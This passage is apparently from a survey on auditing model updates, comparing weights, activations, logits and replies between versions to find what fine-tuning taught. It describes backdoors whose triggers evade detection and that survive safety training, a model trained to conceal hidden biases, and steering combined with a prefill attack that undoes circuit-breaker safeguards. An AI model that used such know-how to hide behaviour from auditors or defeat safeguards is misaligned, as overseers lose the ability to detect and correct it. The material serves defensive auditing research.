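The false positive rate falls as the auditor collects more ordinary conversations. If a new conversation resembles the earlier $n-1$, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,160 directions when the last three layers are left out, as in the experiments, so 45,000 conversations give a bound of about 5%. The measured rates are much lower, probably because one unusual text often sets new minimums or maximums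 along many directions at once. Still, at a rate of 0.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would get 5,000 false positives daily.

If a calibration conversation contains the trigger, the range widens to include it, and the method may miss later uses. The results in the table therefore apply to triggers that are absent from the calibration data or rare enough to stand out.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to steer models. When a conversation fell outside the normal range for a direction, they subtracted the part of the activation that lay along it. In the model with hazardous knowledge removed, accuracy on a biology test had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2%. Steering with narrower ranges raised it to 56.2%, recovering about 77% of the loss, but also intervened on 8.5% of ordinary conversations. An attack that began the circuit-breaker model's reply with a compliant sentence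 never succeeded alone, but succeeded 82% of the time when combined with steering. Both models had kept the knowledge, and steering along a few directions could undo the change that suppressed it. The Harry Potter model was much more resistant. After steering, it recognised Aragog as a creature from the series but named the wrong author.

### What WeightWatch found in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three popular open models with their base versions: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They passed the same million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest or lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then described the top ten and bottom ten in at most ten words each, and they searched the descriptions for keywords. They checked two of the patterns they found by prompting the models.

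| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that mention emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Replies with emoji, on 50 prompts | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Descriptions that mention steps | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Answers containing "first", on 30 maths problems | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The method correctly identified Qwen's frequent use of emoji, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. But the number of descriptions that mention a behaviour is only a rough guide to how often a model shows it. OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama, although both had almost no directions about emoji.

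Some of the other evidence is weaker. Six of Qwen's descriptions mention politics, and Zhong and Raghunathan take this as a sign of training on Chinese political writing. But one of the six, "Conversations about programming, algorithms, and one historical political incident", could describe many kinds of text. A ten-word description can also leave out some of the topics in a mixture. For one Llama direction, the short description mentioned only words cut off in the middle of a sentence, while a longer one listed Chinese political texts, programming help and a Japanese menu.

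OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare them with what the method found. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data but accounted for three descriptions, while politics made up 3.7% of the supervised fine-tuning data and accounted for none. The researchers suggest that data don't always change behaviour, noting that OLMo remained poor at maths despite plenty of maths examples. The mismatch could equally mean that the method overlooks changes spread over many directions.

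In *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhong and Raghunathan describe the method as coarse because it assumes that singular vectors are the right parts to look at and can't handle superposition. They also say that this kind of search can neither prove nor disprove that a released model has a backdoor, because the trigger may not occur in any of the conversations. A secret password, for example, could be absent from a million conversations.

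### What fine-tuning does to existing components

Researchers who trace circuits before and after fine-tuning often find that the model uses the same components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object, in a model and in versions of it fine-tuned on tasks including mathematics. All of them used largely the same circuit, which tracks the position of the correct entity. The fine-tuned models performed better mostly because they used this positional information more effectively. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit with the fine-tuned weights, it performed better than the whole original model.

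An auditor can therefore reasonably start with an earlier version's labels when examining the next one. But the evidence covers only one skill and comes from experiments that ran the models. Comparing the weights could show that a head in the circuit had changed, but not that it still tracked positions.

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem lost in tests when the model still has it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained small models on one artificial task and then fine-tuned them on another. In one case, accuracy on the first task fell from 99.9% to 9.1%, while accuracy on the second rose from about 5% to 100%. The study found that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that were still there, and a little further training on a related task restored them. The steering results for the model with hazardous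 knowledge removed support the same conclusion.

Given these findings, an auditor should consider that a small difference between two versions' weights may contain a switch that training added to turn an old ability on or off. The ability itself would then be in the weights that both versions share.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning seems to change far fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

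The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers and matrices, so they don't narrow the search to a few heads. The exception was layer normalisation, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new models scored as well as the originals or slightly better, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. The frozen weights match automatically, which inflates that percentage.

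The figures also depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight that rose from 0.0001 to 0.000109 would count as unchanged despite growing by 9%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The contrast remains, but it is smaller for some models.

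Many weights can be identical in two versions of a model because of rounding. Developers usually run and publish models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant decimal digits. A change to a weight $w$ disappears in this format if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a typical learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far the optimiser moves a weight in one step. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changed.

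Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. The training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, so far more than 1% of weights differ by the end of a run. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27% of the weights that moved in a single step had a different BF16 value afterwards.

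The apparent sparsity therefore depends on the number format in which the weights are stored. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured changes between successive versions in several formats. Fewer than 1% of weights changed in BF16, 2.4% in the finer FP16 format and 0.07% in the coarser FP8. Miahi and Belilovsky cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity vanished when training used 32-bit numbers throughout. An auditor who reports that 80% of a model's weights didn't change should state the format.

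Mukherjee and colleagues had offered another explanation, that a model needs few changes to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. The two explanations are compatible, because training on such text may produce smaller updates, which rounding then hides. The small updates do exist, since the sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which wouldn't have happened if most weights had received no gradient.

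Zhu and colleagues also argue that rounding can't explain where the visible changes occur. They compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained by reinforcement learning on different data. In one layer's query matrix, the positions that changed in two versions overlapped by 0.58 on average (the number changed in both divided by the number changed in either), compared with 0.43 expected by chance. In another model, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's function, then trained it. The changed positions in those two layers overlapped with those from a run without the edits only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers remained above chance.

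These results suggest that which weights change depends largely on the model's earlier weights and how they happen to be arranged, and much less on the training data. Knowing which weights changed may therefore be of limited help to an auditor trying to infer what the model learned.

Rounding also distorts the rank of a difference. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, which seems to conflict with WeightWatch's focus on a few directions. But suppose training makes this rank-one change to four weights, and rounding removes the smallest entry:

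$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix has rank two, the maximum, but its first singular direction accounts for 97% of the squared norm, so the full spectrum is a better summary than the rank. WeightWatch did well on the models trained by reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback, so weight updates from reinforcement learning can still contain a few strong directions.

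### Large changes and important changes

Ranking heads by relative change helps an auditor decide where to look first, but the heads that changed most are not necessarily the most important. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero could leave a language model with billions of parameters unable to produce sensible text. They called these critical weights super weights and found them in the output matrices of MLPs. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, such a matrix has 45 million entries. Even if the super weight were 50 times the typical size, setting it to zero would change the matrix by less than 1% of its norm, so an auditor who sorted matrices by relative change could easily rank this one near the bottom.

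Even when the auditor compares products of weight matrices, a large difference may have no effect on the model. This happens when a change to a head's OV matrix acts only on directions that the residual stream never contains, or when the head never attends to the tokens the change would affect. To rule this out, the auditor has to run both versions and compare their activations or outputs.

A weight's importance also depends on what one wants to do with it, and weights that a model can't do without are not necessarily good ones to fine-tune. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes failed attempts to fine-tune only super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, while freezing the rest of the model.

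### What a difference leaves out

Subtracting one version's weights from the other's cancels everything the two have in common. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models with a backdoor that made them insert vulnerabilities, and the backdoor survived safety training. If an auditor compared such a model before and after safety training, the difference would contain the effects of that training but not the backdoor. Subtraction would also miss anything both versions learned in pretraining. To find either by subtraction, the auditor would need a version from before the model learned it, and for behaviour learned in pretraining, there may be no useful earlier version.

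A difference in weights also doesn't show why the change happened. WeightWatch found directions for Midjourney prompts in all three released models. The weights couldn't show whether the developers wanted their models to write such prompts or had just collected many conversations that contained them. For OLMo, Zhong and Raghunathan found similar prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that the developers had used for fine-tuning. The likely explanation therefore came from the training data, which the developers of many open-weight models don't publish.

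One way to interpret the difference between two versions' weights is to compare it with a difference produced by training for a known trait. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's. Much of what both copies learned cancels, and the remainder mostly represents the trait. Researchers can add this remainder to the weights of related models to strengthen the trait, or check whether later training moves the weights in the same direction. An auditor could similarly test whether an unexplained update resembles training for flattery, for example. The auditor would have to suspect flattery first, and a close match wouldn't show that the developer intended it.

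## Comparing versions through their activations and outputs

WeightWatch subtracts weights and then runs the fine-tuned model. An auditor who can run both versions could instead give them the same text and compare their activations, the scores they give to possible next tokens, or only the text they write.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the residual stream in roughly the same way on every text. On any one text, other changes obscure the shift, but an average over thousands of texts leaves little else. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this average to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has five steps:

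1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and record the residual stream after the middle layer.
2. At each position $j$, average the new version's vector $h'$ minus the old version's vector $h$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n} \left(h'_{n,j} - h_{n,j}\right)$$

3. Translate each average into tokens. One way is to multiply it by the unembedding. A second, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt made of repeated tokens, so that the model's next token names whatever the vector represents.
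4. Add a multiple of the average to every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests. Use the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.
5. Give the tokens and answers to an agent (GPT-5), which can question both versions before it describes the training.

One Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cat coffee.

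The tests of ADL used 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. These were made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one preferred cats. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A description generally had to identify the broad topic to score 2, and higher scores required details.

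| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Agents without ADL did well mainly on the secret-word models, which openly describe their game.

ADL doesn't locate the change, since the researchers chose the middle layer in advance.

### Why these models may be too easy

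Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the old version's values. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so the shift was making those models worse outside the training topic. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced the activations along control directions.

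Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the effect.

Broad chat training left few or no traces. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models fine-tuned on many kinds of data. The 91% success rate is not a reliable forecast for an ordinary commercial update. Averaging also makes conditional behaviours harder to detect. If a backdoor's trigger is absent from the 10,000 texts, the backdoor adds nothing to $\bar\delta$ unless its training also changed the model's activations on ordinary text.

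### Crosscoders and features that only look new

ADL compresses everything that changed into one vector per position. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, try to separate the changes. A crosscoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation using only a few of them. Feature $j$ has one strength $f_j(x) \ge 0$ on text $x$, which both versions share, but each version has its own direction for it:

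$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j \qquad\qquad h'(x) \approx b' + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d'_j$$

If $d'_j$ is long and $d_j$ is close to zero, the feature helps to describe only the new version. The relative norm difference puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d'_j\rVert - \lVert d_j\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d'_j\rVert, \lVert d_j\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value of 1 suggests that fine-tuning created the feature, 0.5 that both versions use it equally, and 0 that only the old version has it.

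Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a value of 1 can be wrong. To keep the number of active features small, the original training method penalizes each feature in proportion to $f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j\rVert + \lVert d'_j\rVert\right)$. This penalty can cause two kinds of mistake.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak feature's length in the old version to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one. With $f_j$ fixed at 1, training the crosscoder sets the length $d$ to minimise $(c-d)^2 + 0.4d$, where $c$ is the true strength. The best length is $c - 0.2$, or zero if that is negative. The lengths are therefore 0.8 for the new version and 0 for the old one, so $\Delta_j$ is 1 even though the concept was already present in the old version.

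In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept twice. A single feature with length 1 in both versions adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty when its strength is 1. A pair of features, one for each version, also adds $1 + 1 = 2$, so the penalty does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

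Their test for both mistakes, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's direction in the new version and finds the multiple of it that best explains the old version's activations:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d'_j - h(x)\right\rVert^2$$

They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the new version. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means both versions have it. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which mistake occurred. If the missing concept is in the error, the penalty shrank it to zero. If it is in the reconstruction, other features represent it.

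The proposed fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text, so describing a concept twice uses up two places instead of one. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the original method labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most failed the Latent Scaling test. Most of the features that BatchTopK labelled as exclusive to the chat version passed. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing.

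To check whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base version's activations and ran the chat version's remaining layers from there. They measured how much this closed the gap between the two versions' output probabilities near the start of a reply. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%.

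Even the full dictionary closed only 78% of the gap at the start of replies and 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An auditor who reads only the features will therefore miss much of what changed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to combine several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

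Narrow fine-tuning causes a different problem for crosscoders, because a rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error and common features fill the dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the versions don't share, and train those features to predict the difference between the two activations. In all ten model organisms, they found a feature that changed the trained behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it, while older crosscoders succeeded in four to six. They also compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself to check that the method didn't produce false differences. On a similar scale where 0.5 means equal, every unshared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

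By default, they included the organisms' fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder. An outside auditor may not have that data, but they report similar results without it. The method roughly matched ADL except on the model that preferred cats, where ADL did better. Like the Gemma study, it examined a single middle layer, so it does not identify which heads wrote the new features.

### Amplifying the difference in next-token scores

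An auditor can ignore activations altogether and compare only the logits. Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), from Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generates text from an exaggerated version of the fine-tuned model. At each step, it scores a possible next token as

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{new}} - \beta \log p_{\text{old}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, their default, the new probability of a token is proportional to $p_{\text{new}}^2 / p_{\text{old}}$. Suppose a model has learned the false fact that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, but still prefers 350:

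| Next token | Old version | New version | $p_{\text{new}}^2 / p_{\text{old}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "350" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "450" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The new version alone would write "350" three times as often as "450", but after amplification "450" is almost seven times as likely as "350". CDD normally excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the new version, because a tiny $p_{\text{old}}$ could otherwise give a nonsense token a high score.

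CDD also leaves out the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Each text starts from nothing or a single word, such as "The" or "In". The auditor generates ten texts from each of five such openings, and a language model summarises all 50.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested 20 of the false-fact models from the ADL study with a stricter grading scale, on which naming the topic earns at most 2 and a 4 requires at least two exact facts. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.42 across all 20, about what one would expect from a method that mostly recovers topics. They count 19 wins for CDD, but their results show that one of these was a tie. On the smaller models, CDD took 17 seconds on average and ADL took 2,906, about 170 times as long. At 32 billion parameters, ADL took 41 times as long as CDD.

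Amplification accounts for only part of this. With $\beta$ at 0 and no tokens excluded, which is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model, the average was 2.84 for Gemma 3 1B and 3.13 for Qwen3-32B. The default settings raised these to 4.31 and 3.49. Sampling without the chat format and from an almost empty prompt therefore reveals a good deal even without the old version. The default settings worked poorly for Qwen3-32B, and a different setting raised its average to 4.36.

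CDD recovered some details that nobody had meant to teach the model. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in CDD's texts for all five sets of false facts, as a cake researcher in one and a government drug adviser in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents for four of the sets. For the cake set, she appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of CDD's texts, so how often something appears in CDD's texts is an unreliable guide to how often it appears in the training data.

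The method also worked on ten Llama models fine-tuned on existing reasoning datasets. It received full marks on all four models trained on a single dataset without written-out reasoning, while ADL scored 1 or 2. These models are also narrowly trained, so the warning about easy test cases applies equally to CDD and ADL.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

CDD can reveal only what the exaggerated model actually writes. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit may have risen by about 7, but the token will almost never appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such increases directly:

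1. Run both versions on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the old logit from the new one for every token in the vocabulary, and list the 100 largest increases.
3. Rank tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

The result is a list of words, not a description. For the model that preferred cats, it included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", along with fragments of computer code. When a model has learned several topics, a further step can group tokens that rise in the same places. In a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third contained pieces of words in capitals, which came from headings in the training documents.

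Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning text in the training data, up to 2:1, and an agent that used its tokens scored higher. But this comparison covers one Qwen model with one set of false facts, and it used ADL's unembedding method, which had performed worse than Patchscope in the original ADL experiments.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Other researchers had given it false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly during training, then trained it to conceal those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor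 without the list would learn that chocolate is relevant to the model's behaviour but would still have to work out how.

The choice of text also affects which words appear. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities. In many of the models trained with additional ordinary text, the list also filled with pornographic words, probably in part because that text contained online slang. An auditor could easily mistake the pornographic words for something the developer had taught on purpose.

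CDD and Diff Mining need logits for the whole vocabulary from both versions, but no weights or activations. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough.

### Comparing only the text

An auditor who sees only the replies can still compare two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two versions' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of replies, and the researchers look for features of its activations that occur more often with one set. They then checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, measuring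 how often it applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right version.

The two methods did about equally well on these measures. The simpler method gave more general descriptions, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other reported greater use of pipe and hyphen characters. "Competitive" in the title refers to this comparison. Both methods work from replies alone, so the result doesn't show that reading replies is as good as examining the audited models' activations.

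| Versions compared | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found the harmful advice. Only the simpler method found that average replies had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens. |
| Stable and preview releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found more tables. A direct count showed that the share of replies with Markdown tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and with LaTeX equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. |
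| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Neither found the assumption. Both reported shorter and poorer answers. |

The Gemini changes were undocumented, and ordinary use of both releases was enough to find them. Qwen's harmful advice was nearly missed. The sentence describing it identified the right version every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). Gemma's replies to these prompts never stated the model's assumption, so no analysis of the replies could have found it. Kempf and colleagues advise against using these methods alone for a rigorous safety audit.

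### What naming a head adds

None of these methods names a head, and those that look inside the model use a layer that the researchers picked beforehand.

| Method | Access needed to both versions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | Activations | The broad topic of narrow training, sometimes details |
| Crosscoders | Activations on a large amount of text | Separate features that can be strengthened or weakened |
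| CDD | All logits, without the chat format | Exact facts and phrases from narrow training |
| Diff Mining | All logits | Words that training made more likely |
| Comparing replies | Text | Visible habits, such as length and formatting |

An auditor who wants to know what a narrow round of training taught a model doesn't need to locate the change. CDD recovers more exact facts than ADL with less access, and Kocher and colleagues reasonably recommend Diff Mining as an early step in any audit. None of these studies tests its method against a list of changed heads, but an auditor couldn't tell from such a list alone that a model had learned the wrong oven temperature.

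Weights are more useful for finding where a change begins. An auditor could divide the average difference in the residual stream among the heads and MLPs that write to it. But a head's output can change because training altered the head or because training altered something earlier that the head reads. If the attention pattern stays the same, and the head reads $x$ in the old version and $x'$ in the new one, its output changes by

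$$x'\,W'_{OV} - x\,W_{OV} = (x'-x)\,W_{OV} + x'\,(W'_{OV}-W_{OV})$$

Suppose a head's weight is 2 in both versions, but its input rises from 3 to 4. Its output rises from 6 to 8, so comparing activations would flag the head even though training did not change it. Comparing the weights would show that the head gives the same output in both versions whenever it receives the same input.

The model that assumes a female user is a better reason to look inside than the cake facts are, because its replies did not reveal the assumption. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed it. An auditor with that access could look for the assumption in the residual stream without identifying particular heads. Heads would become important at the next step, when the auditor uses ablation and patching to test whether the assumption affects the model's answers and which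 components carry it there.

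## Using AI models to read weights and describe heads

Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. A researcher who spent one working day on each would need about four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Elhelo and Geva saved some of this work by having GPT-4o describe the token lists that MAPS takes from each head's OV matrix. Other researchers have since given AI models more of the job, in three ways:

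| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program synthesis | A head's attention patterns on sample texts | A short program that predicts where the head attends | Run the model with the program's pattern in place of the head's own |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | A fine-tuned model and an adapter trained on labelled examples | A phrase or sentence about what the fine-tuning taught | Try it on models with known fine-tuning |
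| Direct reading | The weights themselves, as text or files | An explanation, or edited weights | Alter the weights in ways that should or shouldn't change the answer |

Only direct reading can work from weights alone, and in its best-known result the AI model also ran the network it was editing.

### A program for every head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. A program receives only the text of a sentence and has to predict the head's attention pattern. It might send all attention to the previous token, or use a grammar parser to find the main word of a phrase. The procedure has four steps:

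1. Run the model on short, simple stories and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Give Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest connections between tokens and ask for a program that reproduces them.
3. Show Claude where the program did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Compare each head with every program written for that model, and keep the best match.

This cost about $150 for BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama-3.2 3B, which have 1,664 heads in total. The main text reports one program per head, but the abstract reports fewer than 1,000 programs.

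If $a_{ij}$ is the real attention pattern and $\hat a_{ij}$ the predicted one, the overlap score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}$$

Every row of both patterns sums to one, so a program that places a share $m$ of the attention correctly scores $m/(2-m)$. If a head always gives 80% of its attention to the previous token and the program gives it 100%, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

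The main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. At those values, a program places between 76% and 80% of the attention correctly. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was harder to imitate.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fit the head better than the one Claude had written for it. When heads were matched only with their own programs, the average scores were 46% and 28%. Most of TinyLlama's score therefore comes from searching a large library, so an auditor shouldn't assume that Claude understood a head just because some program in the library fits it.

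Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs causally by running each model with the programs' attention patterns in place of the heads' own. They started with the best matches and left the OV matrices unchanged. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

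Deleting the same heads is a fairer comparison. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter of the heads were removed. On question-answering tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results for up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. That is too strong for these two models, because a test can't show that the programs reproduce what the heads do if the model scores just as well with those heads deleted.

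Many of the easiest heads to imitate attend mainly to the first token, whatever the text is about. The positions where such a head attends elsewhere may matter more to an auditor. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 999 positions out of 1,000 and to a trigger phrase at the other one. A program that always picks the first token would score 0.998. An auditor could use the program to search text for places where the head's attention differs from the program's prediction. To learn what the head writes when it attends to the trigger, the auditor would still need to examine the OV matrix.

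### Training a model to describe its own changes

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), from Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, makes a fine-tuned model answer a question about its own fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each on something they have chosen, so that they know the right answer for every copy. Then they use LoRA to train a single adapter $A$, which they add to every copy. If $W$ is the original model, $\Delta W_i$ the weight difference of copy $i$, $q$ the question and $y_i$ the right answer, training minimises

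$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\left(y_i \mid q;\; W + \Delta W_i + A\right)$$

Every copy gets the same adapter, so the adapter can't lower this loss much unless it makes each copy's answer reflect that copy's own changes. An auditor would then add the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask that model the question.

In the first test, each copy had a favourite topic that it brought up only after a secret code. One copy of Qwen3-8B compared language models to basketball stars if the message began "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, each copy had learned to write news stories about one invented event, and the adapter had to produce the headline behind them. It trained on 8,760 copies, again with 100 held back. A language model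 graded the answers on a five-point scale:

| | Qwen3-4B, topics | Qwen3-4B, headlines | Gemma3-4B, topics | Gemma3-4B, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked very well on the kind of change it was trained on and was almost useless on the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small, uniform training data and expect more varied data to help. Within the topic task, the adapter worked in some unfamiliar cases. It still scored above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the secret code. It also worked on copies made with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, though noticeably less well for Qwen.

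The adapter could name the hidden topic but not the trigger. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger code, the adapters got none of 100 right in any of five models. One possible reason is that the model can reveal the topic by producing some version of the behaviour, but finding the code requires working backwards through whatever detects it. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for one password, which it stores in scrambled form. Someone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but not what to type. An auditor could thus learn from DIT what behaviour to look for without learning when it happens.

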